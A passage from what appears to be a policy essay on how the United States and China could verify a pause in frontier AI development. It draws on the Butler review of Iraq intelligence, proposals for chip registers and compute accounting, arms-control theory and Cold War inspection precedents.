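During a pause, outside teams would probably be most useful on narrow technical questions, such as how many chips a site holds. Relying on a single team to judge whether China intended to keep its promise would be risky. A government could instead have one team argue that China had stopped and another argue that it hadn't, and have someone with no stake in the answer choose both teams.

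### The Butler review

Britain set up a permanent team to challenge intelligence assessments after its own failure over Iraq. Lord Butler's committee reported on that failure in July 2004, and the UK Government's formal response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), quotes the committee's main conclusions. The committee found that analysts had tended to overreact to earlier errors, and that their worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the "prevailing wisdom".

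Some of the damage came from how the government used the intelligence. In September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's agreed estimates. The dossier did not make the committee's warnings clear enough. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Butler thought it should have left out a prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. Officials also withheld a significant report from defence intelligence experts who could have judged whether it was credible.

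The government promised to label worst cases clearly and to keep its own arguments separate from intelligence assessments. The Ministry of Defence had already given its analysts a proper channel for dissent. The government's response came too early to show whether later estimates improved. Butler also wanted the committee's chairman to be "demonstrably beyond influence", and probably in his last job. Few people would consider an American intelligence director demonstrably beyond influence while also running the government's AI policy, as Clayton does.

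Butler called his committee's other four cases (Libya, Iran, North Korea and the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A.Q. Khan) success stories to varying degrees. He also noted that much of the reliable knowledge about Iraq in the mid- and late 1990s had come from international inspectors, who had been more effective than people realised at the time. Better procedures can stop analysts from claiming too much, but analysts can't use them to find out what the chips in a data centre are doing.

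### Counting and locating chips

The United States and China have no agreed access to each other's AI programmes. Their AI dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

Two papers from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, describe what such access could involve. The simplest proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a register of AI chips. Each country would report where its chips were, and inspectors would visit the sites and check a random sample. Cameras and guards could make sure no chips left between visits.

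With sampling, the counting would take fairly little work. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 5 per cent of the chips at a large site. An inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen chips has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1 per cent have been removed, the inspector would need to look for about 300 for the same chance.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for hidden data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheating government could split 100,000 chips into 20 groups of 5,000. Each group would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes, and could fit into an ordinary data centre. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. Most data centres have nothing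 to do with AI, and some run classified networks, so no government would want foreigners to visit those sites. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could begin tracking them.

This argument is convincing for new chips but weaker for those already in use. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and the difference between those figures is enough for about 260 groups of 5,000. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, which Beijing has strong reasons to protect. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should also monitor data centres.

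A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away.

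### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out whether those chips are being used to train a forbidden model. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre logs its jobs, proves that the log is accurate and shows that the logged jobs leave too little chip time for a violation.

The log would have to be almost complete. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 5 per cent would be about one and a half times the compute that Epoch estimates DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. Inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent to rule out one training run the size of V4 Pro's.

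Inspectors could check a log by rerunning some of the listed jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak anything, which could take years of joint work to build. Inspectors could instead slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the constant exchanges that large training runs currently need. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code. It would work less well if better methods of training across distant sites reduced the communication needed.

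| What the observer needs to know | Agreed measure | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Register, sample counts and cameras | Usable now, if governments allow visits |
| Where the chips are | Timed replies from the chips | Technically simple, but not yet secure against a state |
| Whether a site is training | Slow links between groups of chips | Proposed, using mostly existing equipment |
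| Whether a site is training | Repeating logged jobs in a trusted data centre | Proposed, with years of work needed |
| What an unreleased model can do | Tests inside a protected area of the chip | Basic technology on sale, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Whether people are doing banned research | Interviews and whistleblower rewards | In use in other fields |
| Whether people are doing banned research | Automatic review of code | Similar tools look for bugs, and would need adapting |

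If a pause were to take effect when a model reached a set level of capability, protected testing could let outsiders examine an unreleased model without seeing its weights, but it couldn't show that the developer had no better model elsewhere.

### Research that needs few chips

A chip register wouldn't help much against small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

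The researchers might be easier to watch, since Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a big cluster to test its ideas. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run, they could look for undeclared methods.

Scher lists 28 measures and thinks interviews, whistleblower schemes and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up. American financial regulators have paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee an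 interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could keep the researcher quiet.

Companies could also have several employees sign a statement every few months stating that no forbidden research was going on. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a competent cheat. Methods that check what chips are doing still needed a lot of research in June 2026.

He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do most AI research, because fewer people would then know about a secret project. If ten people knew instead of the 200 in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87 per cent to below 10 per cent.

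### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

Even if all these methods worked, governments might refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors may learn while checking whether a state is keeping its promise, such as which bases are weak or how a factory works. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack.

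In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. An agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement, G is what the cheat gains by being newly armed instead of caught, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight given to the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

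Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 4, G is 12 and k is 0.2. The watching state then needs to detect about 16 per cent of secret arming attempts if arming has a 10 per cent chance of success each period, and about 43 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. A pause therefore needs much better monitoring when a cheat could master the technology quickly.

Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access than the other can safely give. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never produces false alarms, but they acknowledge that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to keep.

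Iraq shows how this problem can cause a false alarm. Inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the security office also guarded him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed these visits to protect Saddam, while senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

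A country may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks. China might object to a chip register for the same reason. If the US government learned that China had far fewer chips than feared, it might decide that tighter export controls would work better than a pause. American companies would worry more about revealing their training methods, which a rival could copy.

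### Where states accepted inspectors

States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" visits to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks they designed a narrower scheme, in which inspectors would watch a single production site with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating might go unseen, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

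Iran later agreed to thorough monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb and where inspectors could have gathered information useful for an attack. After the First World War, Allied supervisors checked German disarmament closely and successfully, but Germany had been defeated and had little choice.

These cases fit Coe and Vaynman's argument, though the INF case also shows that the conflict between transparency and security isn't fixed. New inspection methods reduced it, and it also eased when political leaders in Moscow decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Leaders who want an agreement may be more willing to see the risks of inspection as small, so it is hard to tell how much a milder conflict led to the treaty and how much the wish for a treaty made the conflict seem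 milder.

### Better monitoring may make agreement harder

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make the conflict worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, and chips produce records that nobody can secretly alter. Even brief reports of this kind could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing network is, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from the stored records.

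A government that fears spying will share less. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

The Cold War record is more encouraging than Daley's argument suggests. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later succeeded in the similar SALT I talks because satellites had improved. The sensor for the INF Treaty also made agreement easier. But that sensor was useful for only one narrow question, and nobody could learn much more from its readings years later. A long record of AI jobs would contain much more information, so Daley's warning seems stronger for job logs than for chip counts.

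One of Daley's remedies is to make monitoring "filterable". Experts would specify what each device could reveal beyond compliance, test how much it leaked when queried many times, and limit how long anyone kept the data. The inspected country could check what had been collected. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but those tasks differ greatly from monitoring an international agreement.

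Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating. The tests would follow rules agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent repetition. American and Chinese specialists could start before their governments had settled on terms. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests and later contributed to a test-ban treaty, but it took two decades. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, and expects his measures only to slow the spiral of suspicion.

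### Three inspections or seven

No formula can settle how much certainty is enough to act on. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. The talks also stalled on other points, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

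Suppose a country carried out five secret tests in a year, and seismographs recorded them among 50 unexplained tremors. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about 55 per cent. Leaders can't tell from the calculation alone whether either chance is adequate. They have to weigh the danger of a few hidden tests against the danger of having no ban.

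Daley relies here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how political actors set such standards and sometimes exploit honest doubts. For example, a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions in which this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides could cite science because the muffling effect was real, but they still had to decide how much risk to accept, which the science couldn't determine.

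An AI pause would invite similar disputes over how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. An opponent could always describe a smaller run that inspectors would miss. Some of these objections would expose real defects, especially as training becomes more efficient, so governments couldn't just dismiss them. Governments could agree on a detection standard before the pause and ask anyone who wanted a stricter one to show test results.

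### What to do about a doubtful alarm

A government that suspects cheating could leave the pause immediately. That would make sense if the evidence were very strong, or if the rival could gain a decisive lead within weeks. If the government left on weaker evidence, a single false alarm would end a pause that both sides were honoring.

Under a challenge procedure, the government would first ask for an explanation and then for an inspection. In the earlier example, one alarm raised the estimated chance of cheating to about 44 per cent. Suppose an inspection would clear 90 per cent of honest rivals and 20 per cent of cheats. A rival that passed would then have about a 15 per cent chance of being a cheat, and one that failed about 86 per cent. Either result would be much easier to act on than the alarm alone.

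The inspection procedure has to be fast. Daley points out that if a forbidden run is found only after its owner has trained and copied the model, the other side learns what happened but gets no warning. If a run takes 90 days and inspectors need two months to get permission, they will usually arrive too late. He therefore recommends checks during training as well as quick challenges.

States also have to be willing to use the procedure. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done this. One likely reason is that a challenge amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement could set a fixed number of inspections a year, as the 1963 proposals did, but let each side use them without grounds for suspicion, so that a request would be less of an insult.

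Even so, the rival might refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating, as Iraq did. The agreement could offer another way to answer the same question, such as interviews away from the site or a visit by a third party that reported only whether the rival had complied. Both governments would have to trust the third party to report cheating and to keep spies off its staff.

If doubts remained, the government could respond in graduated steps. Daley's examples are tougher inspections and the suspension of access to each other's markets. The government could also resume training, but only of the kind and size it suspected its rival of doing. Small steps are easier to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong, but a rival that expected nothing worse might decide that cheating was worth the penalty. The two governments would need to agree on the steps, and on how long each could last, before either had reason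 to accuse the other.
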